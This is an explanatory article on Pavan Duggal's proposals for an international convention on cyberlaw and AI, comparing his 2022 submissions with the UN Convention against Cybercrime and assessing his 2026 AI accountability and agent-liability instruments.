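# Pavan Duggal's call for an international convention on AI and cyberspace

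## Pavan Duggal and the forums where the call was made

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who has called since at least 2015 for an international treaty on the law and security of cyberspace. He now also seeks binding international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). He makes the call as a private expert, not on behalf of a government, mostly at a yearly United Nations forum in Geneva and a recurring conference in New Delhi that he directs. Neither meeting can make a treaty, so it matters who writes and who adopts the texts they produce.

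Duggal is an advocate at the Supreme Court of India who works in cyberlaw, the law that applies to computers, networks, data and conduct online. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lists him on its 2023 session page *Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity* as president of Cyberlaws.Net and director of the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity (ICCC). He also founded and chairs the International Commission on Cyber Security Law, and heads the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub. These bodies and his law firm organised many of the sessions described below.

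### Conventions, signatures and soft law

A convention is a treaty, usually among many states, that binds those that ratify or accede to it. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies to make the treaty binding on itself. A state that did not sign can still accede later, with the same effect as ratification. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and guidelines that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them.

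The secretariat of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body in New Delhi, reviewed examples of both binding treaties and non-binding statements on cyberspace in *International Law in Cyberspace* (2015). The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, came into force on 1 July 2004, while a large conference on Internet governance in April 2014 ended in a non-binding statement. Taking part in treaty talks does not commit a state to anything. Japan helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention but joined it only in July 2012, as its delegate recalled at a meeting summarised in AALCO's follow-up paper, *International Law in Cyberspace* (2017).

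### The 2015 statement in Geneva

Duggal made the call at the WSIS Forum, the yearly meeting that follows up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005. The ITU hosts the forum and organises it with UNESCO and the UN's trade and development agencies.

Getting a session there is not hard. The ITU builds each year's agenda from proposals, and its compilation for 2015, *Open Consultations on Thematic Aspects and Innovations on the Format* (2015), has categories for governments, international organisations, civil society, the private sector and academia. Session organisers also supply the write-ups. The ITU disclaims responsibility for the session descriptions in its *Outcome Document* (2015) and for the reported outcomes in its *WSIS Forum 2017* (2017). A recommendation from a WSIS workshop is therefore the organiser's account of what the participants agreed on, not a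 decision of the ITU or a commitment by any state whose officials sat on the panel.

On 25 May 2015 three of Duggal's organisations held such a workshop. ITU's session page, *Cyberlaw*, lists five panellists: Duggal; Tim Unwin; a deputy director-general of India's Department of Telecommunications; and speakers from APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. The 105-minute workshop recommended an "International Convention on Cyberlaw & Cybersecurity" and a working group to prepare it.

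Duggal carried both requests into a policy statement to the forum that same week, published as Duggal (2015), in *High-Level Policy Statements*. The treaty he described is short and general:

- It "should not be highly complex" and should consist of principles and norms that countries across the world already accept.
- Those principles would inform each country's own policies on cyberlaw and cybersecurity.
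- The ITU would start a working group to determine which issues the treaty should cover and where it should focus.

The speech contains no draft articles and doesn't cover enforcement, a treaty body or how many states would have to ratify. That is reasonable for a speech of about a page, and the working group was supposed to work out these details. Duggal's later summary, on the website of the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity, uses what became his usual phrase, "common minimum denominators", meaning the few principles that all states could accept as a starting point.

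The statement uses two names for the treaty. The recommendation is for a convention on cyberlaw and cybersecurity, but the closing sentence, where Duggal urges the ITU to set up the working group, refers to a convention on "Cybercrime and Cyber Security". This is probably a slip, since the rest of the statement and the workshop's text use the first name. But the two names describe different treaties. A cybercrime treaty defines offences and helps police and prosecutors work across borders. A cyberlaw treaty could also cover Internet jurisdiction, mobile payments, virtual currencies and a human right to Internet access, all of which Duggal raised in the same speech. His list of emerging technologies included robotics and drones but not AI.

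It is harder to see what the treaty would add. If states already accept the principles and the treaty is meant to inform national policy, a declaration could achieve much the same without years of ratification. Duggal also called for "complete harmonization" of divergent national laws. A list of minimum principles would fall well short of that, and the statement doesn't specify how the principles would lead to harmonization.

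The workshop's case for a treaty rested on the claim that there were no international arrangements on cyberlaw and cybersecurity that states could readily consult. According to the organisers, panellists and audience agreed on this unanimously. The claim was too strong for cybercrime, because the Budapest Convention had by then been in force for almost eleven years. It is more accurate for cyberlaw in the broad sense.

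The later conference documents and session records discussed below do not mention the ITU setting up the working group. The closest reference is in Digital Watch's *Cyberlaw, cyber security law, internet of things and emerging global trends* (2017), an outside observer's report on another of Duggal's WSIS workshops. According to the report, Duggal described efforts by his own International Commission on Cyber Security Law, together with the ITU, to win global consent on common denominators. The report gives no details of the ITU's part.

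### What states thought of new cyberspace treaties

Duggal made his request to an organisation whose members had just argued over the scope of its mandate. Some AALCO members wanted the UN to govern the Internet, with the ITU at the centre. In its 2015 paper, the AALCO secretariat called this "a distant possibility", and the record it set out supports that judgement.

Before the 2003 summit, China, with support from developing countries, had proposed an Internet treaty and an international Internet organisation. The summit process eventually produced a discussion forum with no decision-making power. In 2012 the ITU tried to revise its telecommunications treaty, and proposals that touched on the Internet split the conference. Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed the result and 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union. At the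 ITU's 2014 conference in Busan, Arab states wanted the ITU to start discussing a legal instrument against mass surveillance. Developed countries widely opposed a bigger role for the ITU, and the negotiators removed the more far-reaching proposals. An ITU working group on a general cyberlaw treaty would have reopened that argument within a year.

Cybercrime was a more promising subject. China had put international law in cyberspace on AALCO's agenda in 2014, and its delegation's points included the need for international rules against cybercrime. Japan welcomed the idea of a UN cybercrime convention but warned against duplicating the Budapest Convention. The secretariat then drafted a resolution, dated about five weeks before Duggal spoke in Geneva, for AALCO to set up its own working group.

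That group met in 2016 and again in February 2017. According to AALCO, its members broadly agreed that the world needed model laws or even a UN convention against cybercrime, and that the key challenge was how to get one. Malaysia's delegate came closest to Duggal's wider idea, suggesting that the Budapest Convention might grow into an all-encompassing cyber treaty. India's delegate regretted that there was no consensus on norms and that law moved more slowly than technology, but the published summary of these remarks contains no request for a treaty. So there was real support among Asian and African governments for a treaty on cybercrime, but little visible support for one on cyberlaw as a whole.

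### The call after 2015

Duggal's workshop at the 2016 WSIS Forum again discussed the lack of a treaty. The main takeaway in Digital Watch's *Cyberlaw, bitcoins, blockchains, cybercrimes & darknet* (2016) was that no international treaty on cyberlaw existed, but that the remedy was to adopt international best practices, which are soft law. A year later, Duggal argued that global challenges need global solutions. Indrajit Banerjee, a UNESCO director on the same panel, said that building any consensus among UNESCO's 195 members is complicated, and spoke of a "minimum working consensus".

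The objections came out most plainly in a WSIS session that Duggal moderated in March 2018, recorded in the live captions of ITU's *Building Confidence and Security in the Use of ICTs* (2018). Judge Stein Schjolberg argued for a UN-level instrument. He said that more than 125 countries had signed or ratified regional agreements on cybersecurity and cybercrime, and that this had led to fragmentation. He thought a Geneva convention for cyberspace was necessary, but suggested that a declaration might suit the situation at the time. It would set standards for legal measures, for investigations through Interpol and for an international criminal court or tribunal for cyberspace, and might take one, three or five years to finish.

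A British speaker in the audience argued against a global treaty, saying that it would take many years and that the effort would do more good if it went into training, public awareness and national computer emergency response teams. He added that states already had agreed norms to work with and that a court would face immense difficulties in gathering evidence. "A Treaty will not protect nations," he concluded. Another speaker disagreed, pointing out that about 47 European states had ratified the Council of Europe's convention, while the world has 197 countries, many with other views. A lawyer agreed with the British speaker, saying that firms were failing to buy protection that already existed.

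The British objection is to a large security treaty with a court. It is weaker against a page or two of agreed principles, which should be quicker to negotiate. But a treaty that short would do even less to stop an attack, so it is again unclear what it would add. Duggal, who was chairing, did not defend his own proposal but said that the differing perspectives deserved respect.

Meanwhile the ICCC was adopting outcome documents of its own. Cyberlaws.Net and Duggal's law firm organise the conference, and the participants adopt the text at the end. Four of these documents, from 2017 to 2021, show what became of the 2015 request:

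- In November 2017 the participants affirmed, in the ICCC's *Outcome Document* (2017), that the world needs "an international legal framework" joining cyberlaw, cybercrime and cybersecurity. They asked the conference to come up with "minimum denominators" of best practice. They did not ask for a convention. The technologies they singled out for legal work were the Internet of Things and the darknet.
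- The ICCC's *Outcome Document* (2018) has the same sentence about a legal framework, and again no request for a convention. AI is now there too. The participants saw an urgent need to act before anyone turned AI "against humanity", and asked the conference to work on legal principles for regulating it.
- In 2020, when the conference met during the pandemic, the participants encouraged "multipartite agreements" among nations and proposed global tribunals or regulators to give Internet users recourse against online intermediaries. The ICCC's *Outcome Document* (2020) deals with AI separately, through safeguards such as certification, tests and periodic checks. It contains no request for a general convention.
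- The ICCC's *Outcome Document* (2021) mentions treaties only for cyberwar, on which the participants wanted UN bodies and other organisations to build consensus. They also asked those bodies to identify common legal principles for regulating AI that could win universal acceptance.

None of the four documents repeats the request for a convention that Duggal had made in Geneva. The participants never said whether "international legal framework" meant a treaty, model laws or a set of principles. The 2018 document is the first to mention AI alongside the call for international law, though its sentence on the framework still covers only cyberlaw, cybercrime and cybersecurity. The link became firmer in 2021, when the participants followed Duggal's method and looked for common principles on AI itself. Duggal tied AI to an actual convention in 2022, when he asked the UN committee then drafting a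 cybercrime treaty to cover the misuse of emerging technologies, including AI.

States could take up the ideas in these documents if they wished, but the participants' approval does not oblige them to, and there is nothing to sign or ratify. The 2018 text closes with approval by "participants from" a list of 81 places, with separate entries for Scotland and the United Kingdom. The list shows where the people attending came from, and nothing in the document suggests that they had authority to commit their governments. Many of the recommendations are also addressed to the conference itself, including 28 of the 84 in the 2021 document.

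Over the next few years, Duggal's WSIS sessions moved towards AI but did not call for a treaty. The description of the 2023 round table lists AI with the Internet of Things and blockchain among the technologies whose legal problems need attention. In May 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub ran a 45-minute session solely on AI regulation. The session's page, ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024), lists national AI laws, liability, transparency and false information produced by AI systems as topics for discussion. It mentions the proposed convention on cyberlaw and cybersecurity only in Duggal's biography, which says he recommended it in 2015. His fuller proposals for AI came later, with the ICCC's 2025 outcome document and the International AI Accountability Forum, which he founded in New Delhi in May 2026.

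## The proposed cyberspace convention and the UN treaty on cybercrime

In April 2022 Duggal sent 91 points to the UN committee that was drafting a cybercrime treaty. The list remains his most detailed treaty text. Russia had started the process, and the United States and the European Union at first opposed it. The General Assembly approved the resolution that led to the talks in December 2019, by 79 votes to 60 (Schjolberg, *A Proposal for a United Nations Convention on Cybercrime*, 2023).

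Duggal wrote the letter *My Submissions During the Meeting of the First Intersessional Consultation* (2022) as director of the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity (ICCC). It follows up a consultation the committee held in Vienna the month before. The letter contains no draft articles. Many of its points only name a subject the treaty should cover, such as amendments or a state's right to withdraw, while others propose a rule.

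### What the 91 points ask for

Duggal sorts crimes into five classes: crimes against persons, against property and against nations, social media crimes, and crimes involving newly emerging technologies. The first three are defined by the victim and the other two by the means, so the classes overlap. A fraud that uses a fake video on social media would belong to at least three. Later points add specific conduct, including ransomware, spyware, trolling, fake news, misuse of cryptocurrency and deletion of incriminating evidence.

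Duggal also wants "data based jurisdiction" to be the foundation of the treaty. He notes that jurisdiction, a state's legal power to apply its law to a case, now depends on territory or on where someone stores or processes the data. He argues that a data-based rule would put all member states on an equal footing, but he doesn't define the rule. If jurisdiction depended on whom the data describes, a hundred states could have equal claims over a company with users in a hundred countries, and Duggal offers no way to choose between them. Another of his points still relies on territory, since it deals with crimes that target computers within a state's borders.

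Service providers would have to preserve relevant data for at least 180 days to give domestic and foreign authorities time to request it. It is unclear whether the period would start with an official request or whether providers would have to keep such data routinely. The difference matters because routine retention would also cover people who are not suspected of anything. Duggal also wants the treaty to make providers liable for crimes on their networks and for crimes that result from their negligence.

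Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence or help in a criminal case. Duggal calls the existing assistance treaties ineffective and complains that they depend on the "subjective will" of the country that receives the request. He argues that states should instead share non-content data (records about a communication rather than its substance) without going through that procedure, but he doesn't describe the channel that would replace it.

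The safeguards take up fewer points but cover a fair amount. Duggal asks for:

- protection of human rights in line with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966;
- privacy, data protection and the protection of victims as integral parts of the treaty;
- supervision by courts or other independent bodies, and attention to the interests of third parties;
- search and seizure rules that agree with existing international law.

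Duggal wants broad, generic wording because technology will have changed by the time the treaty takes effect. He also wants very detailed definitions. The two requests are compatible if the definitions describe what a device does instead of naming today's products.

### The points on AI

Only two of the 91 points mention AI. Point 10 would make it a crime to misuse AI, blockchains, quantum computing, the Internet of Things or any other emerging technology that operates in cyberspace. Point 32 would make coders criminally liable if they code AI for criminal or illegal purposes.

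Point 29 covers people who program a technology for criminal use, and point 31 places responsibility for such misuse on "the relevant human actors behind the same", so nobody could blame the machine. This works well for a person who writes an AI tool to break into bank accounts. It is less clear what happens when a company releases a general-purpose model and a customer uses it for fraud. The company had no illegal purpose, so point 32 does not apply to its coders, and the customer may not have programmed anything.

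The points also leave out harm that an AI system causes through learned behaviour that no one programmed. Duggal returned to this in his 2026 rules on liability for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. "Illegal" is also broader than "criminal", so under a literal reading of point 32, a coder could go to prison for building a tool whose purpose breaks only civil law, such as copying data in breach of a contract.

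### Punishing misuse without intent

Criminal law normally requires a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). In point 11, Duggal asks the committee to consider whether cybercrimes need intent. He argues that people can misuse technology without meaning to, and that states should punish unintentional misuse as well.

Taken literally, point 11 would cover the owner of a home router that criminals have taken over, or an employee who forwards an infected file. Duggal may have had carelessness in mind, but he does not limit the offence to recklessness, which many legal systems punish and which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A recklessness rule for companies that leave critical systems open would be defensible. Point 11 also undoes the limit in his AI proposal, because a coder who had no illegal purpose, and whom point 32 would protect, could still be liable under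 point 11.

Duggal's safeguards do not define what a defendant must have known or intended to be guilty, although proportionate sanctions might reduce the sentence and independent supervision might prevent an unjustified search.

States did not follow Duggal on this point. Every offence in the treaty they adopted requires intent (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for freedom of expression, still objected that the provision on illegal access makes criminal intent optional. That is slightly overstated, because the access itself must be intentional and "without right". A state may, however, choose not to require a further dishonest purpose, such as the aim of obtaining data. The objection matters for security researchers, who deliberately enter systems to look for flaws and may not have the owner's permission.

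A state can close that gap. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records Azerbaijan's declaration that it will treat illegal access as a crime only where someone breaches security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. A law can also relax the requirement of intent without dropping fault altogether. Schjolberg's draft offence of sharing intimate images covers even people who were only reckless about whether the person had consented, but they must also have intended to cause serious distress.

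### Non-content data and privacy

Duggal asks the treaty's drafters to accept that non-content data "does not breach the right to privacy" but helps the police. This is wrong as a general claim. Non-content data includes traffic data, which shows where a communication came from, where it went, when, and for how long. A year of such records reveals which clinic, lawyer or journalist a person contacted and how often, even if nobody reads the messages. It would be reasonable to make the weaker claim that the law can allow easier access to the name behind one account, because the name usually reveals less than the messages in it.

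Duggal's own safeguards point towards the weaker claim. In point 47, he wants states to balance access to subscriber information, which is non-content data, against privacy and data protection rules. This implies that such data can raise privacy issues.

The adopted treaty defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for non-content data. A state may refuse to transfer such data if its own data protection law forbids the transfer. ARTICLE 19 still considers the protection too weak. The general human rights article does not include privacy among the rights it names, and the conditions on police powers mention proportionality but not legality or necessity. The treaty also leaves the details to domestic law, so a government that has joined few human rights treaties has few obligations to meet.

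ARTICLE 19 also argues that the power to collect traffic data in real time allows bulk surveillance. The wording offers some protection because it covers only data associated with "specified communications", but it does not limit how many communications a state may specify.

Duggal wants to avoid mutual legal assistance and sees the requested state's discretion as a defect, but that discretion also lets a government refuse to help another prosecute a dissident. ARTICLE 19 thinks the UN treaty's grounds for refusal are already too narrow, since they don't include prosecution for sexual orientation. Duggal is right that the procedure is slow, and governments had already recognized this. In November 2021 the Council of Europe adopted a second protocol to its Budapest Convention, on enhanced cooperation and the disclosure of electronic evidence.

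### What states adopted in 2024

The committee finished its draft in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Eleven of its articles define offences, including illegal access, fraud, the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering.

| Subject | Duggal's 2022 points | UN convention as adopted |
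|---|---|---|
| AI | Criminalise misuse; liability for those who code AI for illegal purposes | No separate AI offence; general wording that can cover AI |
| Intent | Punish unintentional misuse too | All offences require intent |
| Online speech | Trolling, fake news and disinformation | No such offences |
| Jurisdiction | Based on data | Based mainly on territory; states may add cases involving their nationals |
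| Preserving data | At least 180 days | Up to 90 days under an order, which states may make renewable |
| Company liability | Includes crimes on a provider's network and negligence | Covers participation in the offences; may be criminal, civil or administrative |
| Evidence from abroad | Share non-content data without mutual legal assistance | Keeps mutual legal assistance; authorities may also volunteer information |
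| Safeguards | Human rights, privacy and independent supervision | Human rights and proportionality; review under domestic law |

There is no evidence that Duggal influenced the treaty where the two texts agree, and much of the treaty has an older origin. The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty (version 7 August 2024)* sets the UN text beside earlier treaties. The articles on illegal access, interception, interference with data and systems, and computer forgery follow the Budapest Convention of 2001 almost word for word.

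States outside Europe can join that convention by invitation. According to Schjolberg, it had 68 parties in December 2022, 24 of them non-European. It has since grown to 80 parties. Duggal doesn't mention it in his submission, where he states that "there is no international law on cybercrime", an overstatement like the one at his 2015 workshop.

The treaty's lack of an AI offence leaves a smaller gap than it might seem, because the treaty applies to any device that processes electronic data automatically under a program, including computers that run AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that using AI does not automatically turn an act into a new category of crime. A person who breaks into a network with an AI model commits the same offence as one who does it by hand.

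The UN treaty's article on the misuse of devices comes closest to Duggal's proposal to hold coders liable. It covers anyone who produces a program designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, interception or interference and who intends it for that use. A developer who builds an AI model to write scam messages would fall outside this article, because fraud is not one of the uses it lists. A court could still convict the developer as an accomplice to the fraud.

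### Ratifications and India's position

The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification or accession, according to the United Nations treaty page. In mid-2026 the United Nations counted 79 signatories and three parties. States can sign until 31 December 2026, and many did so in September. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that by 4 December there were 96 signatories but still only three ratifications. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed.

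India signed the UN treaty on 25 September 2026 without reservations, according to Overheid.nl, but has not ratified it. Eleven days earlier, Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026) noted that India had spent five years negotiating the text but was still not among the 82 signatories. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the treaty would strengthen international cooperation for a safer digital future, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026). That reason is too general to link India's decision to any of Duggal's points.

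### A minimal or a detailed treaty

In 2015 Duggal asked for a simple treaty made up of principles that states already accept. The 91 points in his submission go far beyond that. The list is long because he was commenting on a criminal law treaty that others were drafting, and such a treaty needs offences and procedures that a statement of principles does not. But the list also includes subjects that were not ready for a treaty by his 2015 standard. He notes in the submission that there is no global agreement on definitions or on how to attribute a cybercrime to a person, and that countries take different approaches to the liability of intermediaries.

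In *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime* (2024), the legal scholar Xin Wang argued for a modest treaty after comparing the regional cybercrime treaties and the positions that states took in the UN talks. Wang found that protection from cybercrime was becoming a common interest, but that states were competing to set the rules and had not committed globally to basic norms for their behaviour in cyberspace. Some governments, for example, put national security ahead of human rights online. Wang concluded that a universal formula would therefore fail and that states should first aim for a "minimum public order".

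The outcome partly supports Wang. States were able to agree on a much shorter list of crimes than Russia wanted. At the committee's final session, Russia complained that the draft left out its articles on the most dangerous crimes, including terrorist and extremist offences (Russian Federation, 2024). But the treaty is limited only in the offences it creates. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it was committed without a computer.

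Some states do not fully accept even the treaty's shorter list of offences. Qatar rejects the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considers them contrary to Islamic law, its own legislation and its values. Azerbaijan has narrowed three other offences. All three states that have ratified the treaty have also opted out of its clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. States that disagree this much over a text they negotiated for years would probably have disagreed more over trolling and fake news.

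Schjolberg's proposal of January 2023 shows how hard it is to find common ground. In 2018 the retired Norwegian judge had thought that a declaration might be enough, but he now offered a full treaty. He took the committee's working text of November 2022, replaced key definitions and offences with articles from the Budapest Convention, and added an article on international law enforcement. His draft is more usable than Duggal's list because it consists of actual articles. It also takes the opposite approach to territory from Duggal's, with a clause that gives each state authority over the infrastructure, people and cyber activities within its borders. Yet he kept articles on incitement to subversive activities and on extremism, two of the subjects that states later left out.

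The dispute now concerns a supplementary protocol. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also asked the committee to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes, and a session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). Anjum and Abdalla report that China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also suggests liability for firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's longer draft covers the criminal use of AI and has a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. Duggal raised several of the same subjects in 2022, but there is no evidence that he influenced either proposal.

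According to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*, the United States considers the protocol talks premature while the convention is not in force. The European Union, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Private experts may find it harder to take part in the next stage because states failed in January 2026 to agree on how much non-governmental participants may contribute to the conference that will oversee the convention.

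Britain has proposed testing new offences by asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international frameworks also leave a real gap. Most of Duggal's point 10 would fail this test, because hacking and fraud are already offences when committed with AI. The test is harder to apply when an AI system causes serious harm that nobody intended. The convention's offences do not cover such harm, but a new crime may not be the right way to fill that gap.

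## The extension to artificial intelligence

In November 2025 the participants at Duggal's New Delhi conference asked for binding international norms on AI, whereas four years earlier they had asked only for common legal principles. The ICCC's *Outcome Document* (2025) contains 73 recommendations, the first of which is that the conference formally record its appreciation of Duggal. Eighteen are addressed to the conference itself, 24 to the UN and other international bodies, and 31 to governments, companies and others at national level.

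The binding norms would cover the transparency of AI systems, accountability for automated decisions, and legal liability for deepfakes, AI-assisted cybercrime and human rights violations. The participants also wanted enforcement mechanisms. They explicitly called on states to adopt treaties banning lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, but they did not ask for a treaty on AI as a whole.

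Three other recommendations would create international machinery for AI:

- An international AI ombudsperson would take complaints from individuals and groups, investigate them, recommend corrections and report in public. The ombudsperson could not order anyone to pay compensation. Separate recommendations propose tribunals and arbitration for that.
- States would report every year or two to a UN registry on AI risks, serious incidents and what they had done about them. The heading calls this reporting "mandatory", but the text underneath only invites states to do it.
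- For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, there would be international coordination, early warning systems, "containment protocols" and emergency plans. The participants did not specify what would trigger containment or who would order it.

Duggal goes further than the conference did. His Udemy instructor profile, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, lists among his aims a binding convention on cyberlaw and cybersecurity that would include "comprehensive AI governance". He would therefore widen the treaty he proposed in 2015 to cover AI rather than write a separate one.

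### The three instruments of May 2026

Duggal launched the International AI Accountability Forum (IAAF) on 14 May 2026 at the India International Centre in New Delhi. Digital Terminal's advance notice, *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse*, listed the hours as 9:00 to 12:45 and the organisers as Duggal's law firm, the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub and an AI accountability institute that he also leads.

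The forum produced a charter, a compact and a declaration of rights, but only summaries of them appear to be public. The fullest summary is Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*, which reads like a press release from the organiser.

The IAAF Charter sets up the institution, with a permanent seat in New Delhi and nine organs, including a Conference of Parties, a Governing Council, a "Doctrinal Tribunal", a secretariat and a body to certify AI systems. Twelve of the 21 council seats would go to states of the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), enough to carry a vote if the council decides by simple majority. The Charter also names Duggal as Founder, Founding Chairman and Chief Architect, and allows the forum to be dissolved only if every member consents.

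The New Delhi Compact on AI Accountability has 42 operative paragraphs in four parts. The first part sets out twelve principles, and the second lists thirteen obligations for states, such as creating a national AI accountability authority and requiring impact assessments. The third provides for a global index that ranks countries and for a path to a binding convention. The fourth gives states different timelines according to their capacity. The Compact is evidently not meant to be a binding convention itself, since it provides for a path to one, although Digital Terminal describes its obligations as "mandatory".

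One of those obligations is a reversed burden of proof. Someone who sues over a harm normally has to prove that the defendant caused it and, in many cases, was at fault. This is hard for someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system, because the bank and its supplier hold the records. Under a reversed burden, the bank and its supplier would have to show that the system was not to blame. If a bare allegation were enough to shift the burden, companies would have to defend themselves against many weak claims. The rule is much easier to justify if the claimant must first show a plausible link between the system and the harm, but it is unclear from the published summary whether this is required.

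The Universal Declaration of AI Accountability Rights imitates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and, like it, has 30 articles. Some of the rights belong to individuals, including rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to mental privacy. Others belong to communities or nations, including algorithmic sovereignty and fair compensation for data. The two kinds can conflict. For example, a government could use its sovereignty over AI to block a system that its citizens rely on for information, and the summary gives no rule for such a case.

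### Liability for AI agents

The instruments build on the liability framework for agentic AI that Duggal released in March 2026. In 2022 he wanted to punish people who code AI for illegal purposes. His newer rules also cover harm that nobody programmed the AI to cause.

Duggal's main rule is that the more autonomy someone grants an AI system, the more accountable they are for it. Suppose a travel company lets an AI agent rebook customers without asking staff, and the agent cancels a hundred valid tickets. The company would be more accountable than if an employee had approved each cancellation, and it could not use the defence that "the algorithm did it". Duggal also treats opacity as an aggravating factor, so it would count against the company if nobody could explain the agent's actions.

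This incentive is sensible because the company decides how much the agent may do and can add an approval step more easily than its customers can protect themselves. The company also cannot reduce its liability by removing the employees who would otherwise be responsible.

It is less clear who "granted" the autonomy. The developer built an agent that can act alone, the travel company switched off the approvals, and a contractor may have connected the agent to the booking system. The European think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem. It points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer above a certain level of autonomy. Duggal's rule agrees with the Act if the manufacturer grants the autonomy, but leads to the opposite result if the person who turns on self-driving does. The five-tier "liability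 stack" in Duggal's framework may answer this, but the published summary does not explain the tiers.

Duggal bases his case for new rules on what he calls a "liability vacuum", arguing that agentic AI has outpaced every existing doctrine of tort, contract, product and criminal law. This claim is too strong, because the travel company's customers could sue for breach of contract without finding out whether a person or a program made the mistake. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and therefore defeats existing liability law.

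Liability law has gaps, though. A bystander with no contract may have to show that the company could have prevented the harm, which is difficult when an agent behaves unpredictably. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), a report by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, found that Indian liability law is fragmented and relies on general statutes that legislators did not design for opaque, self-learning systems. Singapore's digital and media regulator, IMDA (2026), also treats the matter as unsettled. It convened lawyers from government, academia, private practice and industry to discuss, among other things, who bears the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

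IMDA assumes that AI agents are not legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable. According to Udemy, Duggal would instead make AI a limited legal entity, comparable to a company, so that courts could assign liability more clearly. This conflicts with his own rules. If an agent were a legal person without assets, the company behind it could tell victims to claim against the agent, and "the algorithm did it" would correctly identify who was liable. Compulsory insurance could prevent that, but the profile doesn't mention it.

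The framework would also require operators to keep a tamper-proof log of the complete chain of decisions whenever an agent at level 3 or above on Duggal's five-level autonomy scale carries out a task. Operators would keep the logs for 24 to 84 months, and courts could admit them as primary evidence. The logs could help the travel company's customers by showing which bookings the agent looked at and what it did next. They would not necessarily show why the model chose that action, and protection against tampering doesn't help if the operator never recorded the important step.

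Seven years of complete logs would also hold much personal information. Participants at the 2025 conference wanted data minimisation and deletion rights, and a log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with either. One answer would be to store personal details separately and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of them in the permanent record. The published summary does not show whether Duggal has considered this.

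### The Global South Legal Architecture

Duggal convened another meeting online in late May 2026, about two weeks after the IAAF. The meeting adopted a "Global South Legal Architecture" for AI, according to Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026). Under the plan's three layers, each country would pass a national AI law, write policies for sectors such as health, finance and policing, and follow standards that experts update without new legislation.

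Seven "non-negotiable" pillars would guide every national law:

1. algorithmic sovereignty, a state's right to regulate, audit and restrict the AI systems operating in its jurisdiction;
2. protection against "cognitive colonialism", the gradual transfer of authority over knowledge, language and values to foreign AI systems;
3. a ban on taking personal, cultural, indigenous and behavioural data without consent;
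4. compliance by large technology companies with national law;
5. consent from communities before anyone uses their linguistic, cultural or tribal heritage as data;
6. liability for AI agents, placed on those who mainly benefit from them and control them;
7. protection of indigenous communities and practices from harm by algorithms.

The liability pillar differs from Duggal's March rule, which places liability on whoever granted the autonomy. The party that benefits from an agent can also be different from the party that controls it. The travel company saves the wages, while the developer may be able to change the agent's behaviour overnight.

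The pillars are again called "common minimum denominators", but they go beyond the already accepted principles Duggal had in mind in 2015. The third pillar would bar companies from scraping personal and cultural material without consent, a common way to collect training data. It would also bind developers in the Global South, including any who build the sovereign Indian AI that Duggal wants. A group of countries might bring such demands to a negotiation, but there is no sign that all states already accept them.

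Two texts are supposed to turn the pillars into law. One is a model law that any legislature could adapt and pass. The other is a compact on mutual legal assistance, under which states would recognise one another's AI audits, share information and coordinate enforcement against foreign providers. Most of the deadlines, including those of the IAAF, are still ahead:

| Commitment | Due |
|---|---|
| Committee of 15 to 21 members to draft the model law | Late June 2026 |
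| Model law | About late February 2027 |
| First IAAF Conference of Parties and country rankings | 14 May 2027 |
| Mutual legal assistance compact open for signature | Late May 2027 |

The committee's deadline has passed. Reports of Duggal's public appearances in June and September mention neither the committee's appointment nor the IAAF's advisory board, which was to include former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The organisers had promised to name the board's members within weeks.

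### Who has adopted these texts

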